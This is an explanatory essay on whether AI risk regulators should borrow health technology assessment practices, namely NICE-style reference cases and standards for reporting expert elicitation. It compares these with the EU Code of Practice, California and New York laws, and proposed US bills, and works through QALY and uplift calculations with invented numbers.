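# Should AI risk regulators adopt reference cases and standards for reporting expert judgement?

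## How health technology assessment and AI regulation use models and expert judgement

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of a drug, device or test to advise whether a health system should pay for it. The company that makes the treatment usually supplies the central evidence, a model of how patients would fare over the coming years or decades with and without it. The company profits if the health system pays for the treatment, but patients may lose out if it doesn't, and a public body has to decide before anyone can observe the long-term outcomes.

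Regulators of advanced AI have started to face a similar problem. A developer that wants to release a new system gives them its own assessment of the harm the system might cause. The most serious harms that regulators list have few or no precedents, so the developer relies on tests, models and expert opinion.

HTA bodies have written rules on how a company must build its model and what it must disclose, including how it obtained any expert opinion it relies on. AI regulators have written very few rules of either kind.

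### How a health system decides what to pay for

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, assesses health technologies. A company sends NICE its clinical evidence and an economic model, often a large spreadsheet. An independent academic team, called an external assessment group, checks the submission, reruns the model with assumptions it finds more plausible, and writes a critique. A committee reads both, hears from doctors and patients, and decides whether to recommend the treatment. If it does, the National Health Service in England has to fund the treatment, normally within three months. Canada's Drug Agency and Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee do similar work for their governments. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review in the United States is a private non-profit with no legal power, but insurers can use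 its reports when they negotiate prices.

NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as a common unit for comparing treatments as different as cancer drugs and hip implants. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period at lower quality. The most important figure for the committee is the cost per QALY gained, which is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it brings, both measured against the alternative.

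Take an invented drug for heart failure. Patients on standard care live four more years on average, at a quality of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. That makes 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 QALYs, and their care costs £10,000. Patients on the new drug live five years at a quality of 0.7, or 3.5 QALYs, and cost £32,000. So:

(£32,000 − £10,000) ÷ (3.5 − 2.4) = £22,000 ÷ 1.1 = £20,000 per QALY gained

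For many years NICE treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the limit of good value. In December 2025 the British government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000, and the drug passes under both the old and new limits.

The company measures the new drug's benefit against a comparator, in this case standard care. Suppose an older drug already gives patients 3.0 QALYs for £15,000. Compared with that drug, the new one costs £17,000 more and adds half a QALY, or £34,000 per QALY gained. Changing the comparator therefore changes the cost per QALY, even though the new drug is the same.

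If the trial lasted only two years, the fifth year of life is a projection, and the committee will want to know how much the result depends on it. A sensitivity analysis tests this by rerunning the model with different assumptions. If the drug adds half a year of life instead of a full year, at the same cost, the figure against standard care rises to about £29,000. If it improves quality of life without extending it, the figure is £55,000.

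No trial has recorded how many patients on the new drug are alive after ten years, so the company asks heart specialists to estimate the number and enters their estimate in the model. The opinion of six cardiologists may therefore be the reason the drug looks like good value to the committee. NICE prescribes much of the method for these models and publishes guidance on how to collect and report expert judgement.

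### Risk models, uplift and safety cases

Frontier AI is a loose name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most existing risk management standards for AI predate these systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standards address narrow systems, and that the field has changed so quickly that there is no stable scientific consensus on what should replace them.

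One candidate is the risk model, an explicit chain from an AI capability to a harm, with a likelihood and severity for each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these to estimate the probability of the whole failure.

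Here is a toy version for AI, again with invented numbers. Twenty criminal groups a year try to shut down a regional power company. Each has a 1% chance of success, and a success does €100 million of damage. Expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × €100 million = €20 million a year. An AI system that helps with hacking raises each group's chance to 3% and expected damage to €60 million a year. The difference of €40 million a year is the system's uplift, meaning the increase in what someone can do, or in expected harm, that is due to an AI system. Developers use the word in both senses, which causes some confusion. For example, a test may find that novices with the AI complete twice as many steps of an attack as novices without it. This measures uplift in ability, and converting it into euros requires the remaining steps in the chain.

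The comparator matters as much here as it does for the heart drug. Suppose attackers can already download a free model that gives them a 2.5% chance. Measured against that model, the new system adds only €10 million. Developers would prefer this comparison, but if they all use it for every release, each new model can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

The sensitivity analysis works for AI too. If the AI also draws in new attackers, so that thirty groups try instead of twenty, the uplift over a world without AI rises from €40 million to €70 million. Of the four inputs, the developer can test only something close to the success rate with its system. The number of groups, their success rate without AI and the damage depend on other people's data or on someone's judgement, as does the step from a test environment to a real network. Jackson and colleagues doubt that the nuclear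 method can be applied to AI unchanged, because reactor engineers can list and bound the ways a plant might fail, and nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose system in the open world.

Some developers prefer a safety case, in which they set out step by step why they think a system is safe enough to use under particular conditions, and give evidence for each step. A safety case need not include a probability. A developer might argue that its model cannot perform a dangerous task, or that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it for one. A risk model can serve as evidence in a safety case.

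### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have already passed into law, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is based on the AI Act. Three more proposals were before the US Congress on 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their main terms.

| Rules | Status | Fixed method for estimating risk? | Duty to disclose assumptions? |
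|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | No | In part, and mainly to the regulator |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No specific duty; developers publish summaries |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No specific duty; developers publish summaries |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None among the main terms; no binding federal safety standards | None among the main terms |
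| MONITOR Act | Bill | None among the main terms; approval before release | None among the main terms |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None among the main terms; government would set safety standards | None among the main terms |

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyber-attacks or humans losing control of a model. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another. The drafters assumed these duties would fall on only five to fifteen companies.

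The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code, lists all the duties. A company that signs must write scenarios for each systemic risk, gather background information, test the model, model the risk and then estimate it. The Code names no modelling method, but Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of such models accept as best.

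This may do more harm because, according to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. They compare two leading proposals. One estimates the likelihood and severity of particular scenarios. The other sets risk thresholds with a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. A company could presumably use either, or something else, and defend the choice as state of the art.

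The Code leaves the format of the answer just as open. Under Measure 3.4 a company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. Two companies with equally dangerous models could report "moderate" and "1–3% × €50–200 million", and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives these reports, could not tell which company thought the danger was greater.

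The Code is detailed on other matters but loose about the risk estimate itself. It requires a company to submit at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, suggests 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, and specifies the strength of encryption for a model's files. One of its recitals offers a reason for the looseness: finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and companies should be free to show that another approach works as well or better.

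The Code goes further on disclosure. Each company's report to the AI Office must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also contain the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and explanations of "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" and built into other systems. This wording does not clearly cover assumptions about other numbers in a risk model, such as how many groups will attempt an attack. The Code's clearest rule on assumptions applies instead to a company's forecast of when its models will reach the next level of risk, which must come with its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The drafters could have used the same wording for risk models.

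The Code gives expert opinion even less attention. "Expert interviews and/or panels" appear in a list of optional ways to gather background information. The Code has no rules for these panels on who counts as an expert, how to question the experts, or what to do when they disagree. A company must be able to justify its choice of methods, but it gives the AI Office that justification only on request, and the public gets at most a summary.

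NICE's committee decides before the health service has to pay, but under the Code the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market.

However, the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these include evaluating models before release, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026),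 in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this threat as new in connection with actual incidents.

By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessment in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the press report of this and an open letter from civil society groups who want the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check them. So far the questions about risk assessment have come after the event and company by company, whereas an HTA body would have settled many of them in advance for all companies.

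American states have chosen to make AI developers publish information about risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced this partly to the fight over California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, after which state legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a document on how they assess catastrophic risk, and summaries of those assessments when they release a new model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. A summary that gave only the conclusion of an assessment, without its inputs, would seem to satisfy both laws.

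The two states do specify one part of a method, the outcome to be assessed. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and New York's has the same single-incident condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, omits that condition. Twenty separate attacks that each did $100 million of damage would fall outside the state definitions but might well fall inside the federal one. The same model, with the same evidence about it, could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under one definition but not another. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could also override state laws on frontier developers.

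The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which makes it the closest of the three to what NICE does. Both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

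The bills matter for HTA-style rules because of the power they would give a regulator. A body that sets safety standards, as under the SAFE AI Act, could later add a method for risk estimates to those standards. A body that approves releases, as under MONITOR, would have to decide what a complete application must contain. External audits may begin before either body is in place. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, who may start work before anyone has settled what a risk estimate should contain.

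### How developers report their assumptions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, illustrates the practice. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The model is now old, but the card's chapter on biological weapons is more explicit than most. Anthropic ran a trial in which one group of people had only the internet and another also had a version of the model without its safeguards. Both groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the other group.

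This comparison is well reported, because a reader can see what Anthropic measured and what the comparator was (the internet alone). It is harder to follow how Anthropic decided whether a factor of 2.5 was dangerous. It compared the figure with a cut-off from simplified estimates, which were based on its own account of how an attack might unfold. It judged the result close enough to the cut-off that it could not rule out the need for stricter protections, and it released the model with them. But the card does not give the inputs to those estimates, such as how many people might try or how often a better plan on paper would lead to a working weapon. Biosecurity experts also probed the model, and the card summarises their views in prose, without probabilities.

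The equivalent for the heart drug would be publishing the trial result and the committee's decision without the model that connects them. The decision was cautious and may well have been right, but an outsider could not rerun the estimate with thirty attackers instead of twenty.

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also found that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. GovAI, a research organisation, attributes this to the discretion that the EU's rules allow. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its own work matches the Code. But even a company that follows the Code fully can produce an estimate that can't be compared with a competitor's.

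### A prescribed method or a disclosure rule

Two quite different remedies are possible, and it is easy to run them together because HTA uses both.

A reference case is a set of methods that a decision-making body prescribes so that every submission includes one analysis done the same way. In the power company example, it might require every developer to measure uplift against a world without advanced AI, count expected damage over one year, and report the result in euros. Developers could add other analyses if they thought the prescribed one was misleading, but the regulator would still get at least one comparable figure from each developer.

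A reporting standard lists what an analysis must disclose and leaves the choice of method to the analyst. The best-known example in health economics is CHEERS, a checklist for published economic evaluations. Under a similar standard, a developer could choose the free downloadable model as its comparator and arrive at €10 million. It would have to disclose and justify that choice, and say where the figure of twenty groups came from. Readers who disagreed could substitute their own numbers, though they would still have trouble comparing two developers who had made different choices.

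Rules on expert opinion can take either form. A regulator could prescribe a procedure for structured expert elicitation, which is a documented way of obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements, including their uncertainty. Or it could let developers consult anyone they chose, but require them to report who the experts were, what they answered and how much they disagreed.

Nobody appears to have proposed applying the HTA rules to AI in exactly these terms, so the positions for and against have to be assembled from related proposals. GovAI's proposal, which is close to the second remedy, recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standardised format. It presents this as a way to meet requirements that the Code states only in general terms. A regulator could adopt such a rule while the science is unsettled, whereas a reference case would require it to choose a method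 first, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on which method is best.

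## How a reference case works in health technology assessment

The reference case began in the United States because cost-effectiveness studies were hard to compare. Health economists were publishing many of them by the early 1990s, but the studies differed in whether they counted lost wages, for example, and in whether they followed patients for five years or for life. The US Public Health Service convened a Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, which reported in 1996. The Panel let researchers keep their own methods but asked them to add one analysis that followed a common set of rules. This analysis was to count costs and benefits to society as a whole and discount future ones at 3% a year.

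The Panel could only advise researchers, but NICE had to make decisions, and in 2004 it wrote a reference case into its own methods guide. In a later edition, NICE explained that its committee needed consistent methods and that it had chosen the approach most appropriate for the committee's purpose. This is easier to defend than the broader claim that the chosen methods are the best in economics.

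A Second Panel updated the American recommendations in 2016. Many researchers had kept counting only health care costs despite the first Panel's recommendations. The new Panel asked for two reference cases, one for costs and benefits within health care and the other for those to society as a whole.

Some reference cases state principles and leave much of the method to the analyst. The best known has eleven principles and comes from the International Decision Support Initiative, a network that helps low- and middle-income countries decide which health care to fund. One principle is that a study should look far enough ahead to capture all the costs and effects that matter to the decision, and should discount them at an appropriate rate. The Initiative adds more specific advice, including a standard discount rate of 3%, but encourages analysts to try other rates where a country's circumstances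 call for them.

Principles suit a body that serves many governments with different budgets and data. They also require less agreement on methods, so they would be easier to write for AI risk. But two analysts can follow the same principle and produce figures that a regulator can't compare.

### The methods NICE prescribes

NICE (2022) sets out its reference case in a manual last updated in March 2026. The summary table has thirteen elements, most of which fix a choice that a company could otherwise make to suit its product.

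An appraisal starts with the scope, a document in which NICE defines the patients, the treatment, the alternatives and the outcomes that matter. NICE publishes a draft and consults companies, doctors and patient groups for two or four weeks. The company can argue for changes, but NICE decides. The company must then justify any difference between the scope and its analysis. Without a scope, a company could define the question around the patients who did best in its trial. NICE allows separate results for subgroups, but it wants a clear reason, biological or otherwise, to expect a difference, and it is suspicious of searches through the data for favourable groups.

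The scope also lists the comparators. NICE looks for established practice in the health service, which can include cheap generic drugs and even drugs not licensed for the condition, if doctors commonly use them. A company free to choose its comparators would leave these out. The invented heart drug from earlier cost £20,000 per QALY gained against standard care but £34,000 against an older drug. NICE asks for a "fully incremental analysis", which ranks all the options by cost and compares each with the next best one. The older drug costs £5,000 more than standard care and adds 0.6 QALYs, or about £8,300 per QALY gained. The new drug costs £17,000 more than the older drug and is judged against it, so the £34,000 figure applies instead of the £20,000 one.

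The perspective determines whose costs and benefits count. NICE counts all health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers. The only costs it counts are those to the health service and publicly funded social care, so it excludes lost or gained productivity. Suppose the heart drug allows patients to go back to work and earn an extra £10,000 on average. If the company could subtract these wages from the cost, the figure against standard care would fall from £20,000 to about £10,900 per QALY. The 1996 Panel would have wanted the wages considered, but NICE leaves them out because it aims to get the most health from a fixed health budget, and wages don't return to that budget. Counting them would also raise a fairness concern, since a drug for people of working age would look better than an equally effective one for pensioners.

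NICE is less exact about the time horizon, the period over which the model counts costs and benefits. It must be "long enough to reflect all important differences" between the treatments, which means the patient's whole life if the treatments differ in survival. A company whose drug worked quickly but damaged the kidneys after ten years would prefer a five-year horizon, which would leave out the damage. But a long horizon takes the model far beyond the trial, where the company has no data of its own. NICE therefore asks for several scenarios, including one in which the benefit ends when the treatment does.

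Companies must carry out a systematic review, meaning a search for all relevant studies under a protocol written in advance. More than one reviewer should check the studies, and the company must record which ones it excluded and why. Otherwise, a company could cite only the trials in which its drug worked. NICE prefers randomised trials that compare the new treatment directly with the alternatives. If there are none, a company can compare two drugs from separate trials through a third drug, or a placebo, that both trials used. It should not simply compare patients who received its drug in one trial with patients who received a rival in another, because the two groups may have differed from the start. If it does, NICE treats the result as observational evidence and more uncertain.

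### How NICE fixes the value of a QALY

A company could also gain a lot from choosing how to measure quality of life. A questionnaire about itching will make a skin cream look more impressive than a questionnaire about general health, and a doctor may judge a patient's improvement more generously than the patient does. NICE therefore prefers one questionnaire for adults, the EQ-5D, which patients fill in themselves. It asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A "value set" then converts the answers into the quality score that goes into the QALY. Researchers derived these scores by asking a representative sample of the British public to choose between states of health.

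NICE recently replaced the value set, and the change clearly shows how much one fixed element can matter. The old set, 3L, allowed three levels of answer to each question, and the new one, 5L, allows five. The new set generally gives patients higher scores and leaves a smaller gap between the best and worst states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient with a chronic illness scores 0.5 under the old set and 0.65 under the new one. A drug that keeps this patient alive for another year, still ill, would now gain 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5. A drug that cures the illness for a year without extending life would gain 0.35 instead of 0.5.

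NICE (2026) consulted on the change from April to May, and researchers recalculated 39 past decisions for the consultation. NICE reports that the median cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer drugs and rose by 59% for drugs that treat other conditions, such as migraine and psoriasis, without extending life. The 59% figure is based on only 11 estimates, and the health gains in that group were so small that a modest price cut could offset much of the rise. Still, the drugs and trials were the same in both calculations, and only the method of turning questionnaire answers into a score had changed.

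*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the British drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE confirmed the new value set on 27 August 2026. Under the consultation plan, NICE would apply it only to appraisals that started after publication and would not reopen old decisions because of the new set alone. This spares companies a change of rules during an appraisal, but for a time the committee will use two value sets. To make such revisions, NICE selects a limited number of topics each year, reviews the evidence on them, consults where necessary, and sends major departures to its board for approval.

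### Discounting: one number that changes the result

Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. The usual reasons are that people prefer good things sooner and that money not spent today can be put to use in the meantime. A benefit that arrives after *t* years is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual rate. A QALY in 40 years' time counts as about a quarter of a QALY now at NICE's standard rate of 3.5%, and as a little over half at 1.5%.

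The effect is largest for treatments that cost a lot at the start and work for decades, as some gene therapies may. Take an invented treatment that costs £400,000 more than current care, all of it at the start, and yields an extra 0.5 QALYs a year for 40 years. Without discounting that would be 20 QALYs. If each year's benefit counts at the end of the year, the discounted total at 3.5% is:

0.5 × (1 − 1.035^−40) ÷ 0.035 ≈ 10.7 QALYs, or about £37,500 per QALY gained

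At 1.5% it is:

0.5 × (1 − 1.015^−40) ÷ 0.015 ≈ 15.0 QALYs, or about £26,700 per QALY gained

The treatment's cost per quality-adjusted life year is above NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000 at the higher discount rate and near the bottom of it at the lower rate. The choice of rate alone changes the likely verdict. A company free to choose would pick 1.5%, while the maker of a drug whose costs came late and whose benefits came early would want the highest rate it could defend. NICE also requires the same rate for costs and health effects, so that a company can't discount future costs at a high rate and future benefits at a low one.

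NICE lets its committee consider the lower rate only if three conditions all hold:

- without the treatment, the patients would die or have a very severely impaired life;
- the treatment is likely to restore them to full or near-full health;
- the benefits are likely to last for a very long period.

The example gives too little information to tell whether the treatment would qualify. A gain of 0.5 QALYs a year could mean that people who would have died now live at a quality of 0.5, which is far from full health and fails the second condition. It could also mean a rise from 0.4 to 0.9. A quality of 0.9 is close to full health, but the committee would have to decide whether 0.4 was a "very severely impaired" life. NICE gives no number for either condition, so even this part of the reference case depends on judgement.

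The committee must also have a highly plausible case that the benefits will last, and must be satisfied that the model or a commercial agreement addresses any costs the health service couldn't recover. These requirements matter because, as the table shows, the health service will already have spent the £400,000 if the treatment stops working after ten years.

| Discount rate | Benefit lasts 40 years | Benefit lasts 10 years |
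|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | £37,500 per QALY | £96,200 per QALY |
| 1.5% | £26,700 per QALY | £86,700 per QALY |

The duration of the benefit matters far more than the rate, and no rule about methods can determine it. But because NICE fixes the rate, the committee can spend its time on the duration, which depends on the treatment.

### When a company wants to use another method

A company can present analyses that depart from the reference case, but it should also include one that follows the prescribed methods. It must justify each departure, quantify its likely effect, and keep the results clearly separate from the reference-case results. The committee then discusses how much weight to give the alternative analyses.

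In the example, the company would show £37,500 per QALY as its reference-case result and £26,700 as an additional one, and explain why it thought the three conditions applied. A committee member could see at once that the company's preferred discount rate lowered the cost per QALY by £10,800. If the company had been free to report only the lower figure, the external assessment group might still have noticed the discount rate in the spreadsheet and rerun the model, but only if it had time.

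Some departures are harder to make than others. If a company argues that the EQ-5D doesn't suit a condition, NICE normally expects it to show from peer-reviewed research that the questionnaire misses important aspects of health and performs poorly in those patients. NICE needs the agreement of the Department of Health and Social Care to include savings for other parts of government, such as those from less crime after a treatment for drug addiction. If a trial used a different questionnaire, a company can convert the answers to EQ-5D scores with a statistical formula, but NICE counts even this as a departure, and the company must show how well the formula fits.

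### What a company must show about its model

NICE prescribes much less about the model itself. It does not think a single definition can cover everything that makes a model high-quality, so it lets companies choose the type and structure. A company might divide patients into groups such as "stable", "in hospital" and "dead" and move a share of them between groups each month, or it might simulate patients one at a time. It has to document and justify the structure for each new decision, and NICE's past approval of a similar model is not sufficient justification. If experts helped to design the model, the company must report how many there were, how it chose them and what they did.

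The company must also describe how it checked the model for errors and report the results of its validation, which tests whether the model's predictions are believable. It must break the model's results down into intermediate figures, such as the share of patients who have died by certain dates. A doctor who can't audit a spreadsheet can still use these figures to tell that, for example, a 60% chance of living another ten years is too high for a particular kind of heart patient.

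NICE has more detailed rules for surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. A trial may show that a drug lowers cholesterol but end too soon to show whether it prevents deaths. NICE distinguishes three levels of evidence for the link between the measurement and the outcome. The weakest is a plausible biological explanation. The next is studies showing a consistent association between the two. The strongest is randomised trials in which treatments that changed the measurement also changed the outcome by a corresponding amount. NICE expects the company to quantify the uncertainty in the link and carry it through the model. AI developers face the same problem when they score people's written plans for an attack and want to know how many real attacks would follow. Developers would have to rely on the weaker levels of evidence, because nobody can ethically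 run the trials that would provide the strongest.

Projections beyond the trial need similar care, because a curve that fits two years of trial data well may give absurd survival figures for year fifteen, and several curves that fit equally well may differ widely by then. NICE therefore asks whether the projection makes clinical sense and agrees with outside data, such as long-running patient registers, as well as how well it fits the trial. It also wants alternative scenarios for the drug's effect, which might fade gradually, last as long as patients take the drug, or continue after they stop. Where the plausible range is hard to define, as with very rare diseases, NICE suggests asking experts for it through a formal procedure.

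### Estimating the chance of a wrong decision

A single cost-per-QALY estimate doesn't show how far it might be from the truth. NICE asks companies to consider several sources of uncertainty, because each needs a different test. If the structure of the model may be wrong, the company should run separate scenarios with other plausible structures. If it is unclear which study to use for an input, the company should repeat the analysis with a different study or without the doubtful one. Even the right study gives an imprecise estimate, because it included a limited number of patients.

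For this last kind, NICE expects a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. The company enters a range of possible values for each input, with a probability for each value. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the company runs the heart drug model 10,000 times and the cost per QALY is above £35,000 in 2,500 of the runs. If £35,000 is the most the committee would accept, there is a 25% chance that it would reverse a decision to recommend the drug if it knew the true value. NICE asks companies to report this probability and to give results for both ends of its threshold range.

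Changing one input at a time still helps show which inputs matter most. A company can also calculate a switching value, the point at which an input would change the decision. In the main analysis, the heart drug adds a year of life. If it adds only about eight months and nothing else changes, its cost per QALY rises to £25,000, and if it adds about four, to £35,000. The committee can then ask the heart specialists whether a gain of less than four months is realistic, which is easier to answer than whether the whole model is right.

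The 25% figure is limited because it depends on the ranges the company entered and the model structure it chose. A company that enters overly narrow ranges will get a misleadingly low probability of error. NICE requires companies to justify their ranges and present an overall assessment of uncertainty, including whether the analysis has captured it adequately and which uncertainties further evidence is unlikely to reduce. These requirements help with uncertainties that somebody has already identified.

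The committee is normally more cautious when the evidence is weaker, and it wants more certainty when a treatment would use a large share of the health service's resources. It can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, children, and innovative and complex technologies, where good evidence is hard to obtain. It can also recommend a promising drug for a limited period while the company collects more data.

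### What a reference case leaves to judgement

A company can follow every rule in the manual and still enter a survival estimate that turns out to be twice the real figure. The reference case makes the estimate easier to find and shows the external assessment group what to test, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate or that the model is free of mistakes. If two drugs have reference-case results of £24,000 and £28,000, those results were calculated by comparable methods, but the difference between them may still be due to errors in two uncertain forecasts.

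The reference case doesn't bind the committee either. NICE has no exact figure above which the committee must refuse a treatment or below which it must accept one. Below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally bases its decision on the estimate, and if it refuses the treatment anyway, it must explain its doubts about the inputs or the certainty of the result. Above that figure it also considers health inequalities and benefits not captured by the QALY, and above £35,000 it needs an increasingly strong case to accept the treatment.

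The committee can also give extra weight to QALYs for people with severe conditions. In the reference case every QALY counts equally, but the committee may multiply the gain by 1.2 if patients stand to lose at least 85% of their remaining healthy life, or at least 12 QALYs, and by 1.7 in the most severe cases. If the £400,000 treatment qualified for the 1.2 weight, its cost per QALY would fall from £37,500 to about £31,200, inside the normal range, with the discount rate still at 3.5%. The committee must explain such decisions in the published guidance, citing the evidence and what the experts told it.

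## How expert judgement is elicited and reported in health technology assessment

Even under a reference case, a company that asks cardiologists to estimate ten-year survival on the heart drug could pick friendly experts, ask them leading questions and report only the average. NICE therefore also has rules on expert judgement, and health economists have written detailed procedures for collecting it.

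### When NICE accepts expert judgement as evidence

NICE accepts estimates from experts when trials, observational studies and patient registers leave a gap, or when the committee thinks such estimates appropriate in light of the other evidence. It calls this expert elicitation and warns that the results carry a risk of bias and high uncertainty, whatever the method. It prefers structured methods because they are designed to reduce bias and give some idea of how unsure the experts are, but companies may still use unstructured ones. Under NICE's manual, a structured exercise should follow an existing protocol, such as the Medical Research Council's.

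NICE distinguishes elicitation, in which experts' answers take the place of data, from expert opinion, which supplements, supports or challenges existing data. A cardiologist who calls a projected survival curve optimistic is giving an opinion. If the company asks her how many of 100 patients will be alive after ten years and how sure she is, and then enters her answer in the model, that is elicitation. In practice, a company can obscure this distinction by asking "Is 20% about right?" and, when the expert agrees, presenting the figure as the expert's own.

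This may be why the reporting rule covers both elicitation and any opinion expressed as a number. NICE recommends a method for expert judgement, but the company must clearly report the methods it used from the planning stage on, including how it found and selected the experts and how it combined their answers or reached a consensus. It should follow existing reporting guidelines where possible.

### The Medical Research Council protocol, step by step

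The protocol came out of a research project that the UK's Medical Research Council helped to fund. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) compared 16 existing guidelines, reviewed 21 cost-effectiveness studies that had used elicitation, and ran three experiments before writing a procedure for HTA.

The company begins by choosing questions that the experts can answer from experience. A model may need an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death in two groups of patients, but cardiologists don't observe odds ratios in the clinic. The company should ask what share of each group would die and calculate the ratio itself. It also has to allow for answers that depend on each other. If more patients than expected survive five years, more will probably survive ten, so the company can ask for the five-year figure first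 and then for the share of those survivors who would live another five years.

Next, the company recruits at least five experts. They should know the disease well, but they don't need statistical training, because the company can teach them what the task requires. Bojke and colleagues want the panel to have a range of views and to include some experts who had no part in designing the exercise. They also want conflicts of interest recorded. They warn that asking experts to recommend colleagues may produce a panel of like-minded people. Searching by publications or experience avoids this, though for a rare disease there may be too few specialists to choose from.

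The company tests the questions on a few people and then trains the panel. The training includes common biases such as anchoring, where people adjust too little from the first number they see. Experts also tend to confuse uncertainty with variation between patients. A cardiologist who answers that patients live "between one and twelve years" is describing how much patients differ. The model needs a range that shows how unsure she is about the average, such as four to six years.

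Each expert then answers separately, usually in one of two ways. In the "chips and bins" method, the cardiologist gets, say, 20 chips, each worth 5% probability, and spreads them over possible values for ten-year survival. She might put 2 chips on 0–10%, 8 on 10–20%, 7 on 20–30% and 3 on 30–40%. She therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that ten-year survival is below 20%. In the other method, the company sets the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. For example, she might name the figure that ten-year survival is equally likely to be above or below. In both methods, she sees a graph of her answer and can revise it.

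An analyst turns the answers into a smooth probability distribution. The cardiologist's chips give a probability of 0.10 that survival is at most 10%, 0.50 that it is at most 20%, and 0.85 that it is at most 30%. The analyst picks a family of curves and looks for the member that comes closest to these three points. One common method minimises

R(θ) = Σ (pᵢ − F(xᵢ; θ))²

where pᵢ is the expert's probability that the true share is at most xᵢ, and F(xᵢ; θ) is the probability according to a curve with parameters θ. For a share between 0 and 1 the usual family is the beta distribution.

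The fitted curve can also reveal overconfidence. The cardiologist's chips fit a beta distribution that carries about as much information as following 20 patients and finding four of them alive after ten years. *Technical Support Document 26* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an expert whose central estimate is 5% and who is 99% sure the figure lies between 3% and 7%. Her answer is equivalent to having followed 948 patients, which should raise questions if she has treated only a hundred. The document adds that this is only a rough check, because experts know things that don't translate neatly into a number of patients.

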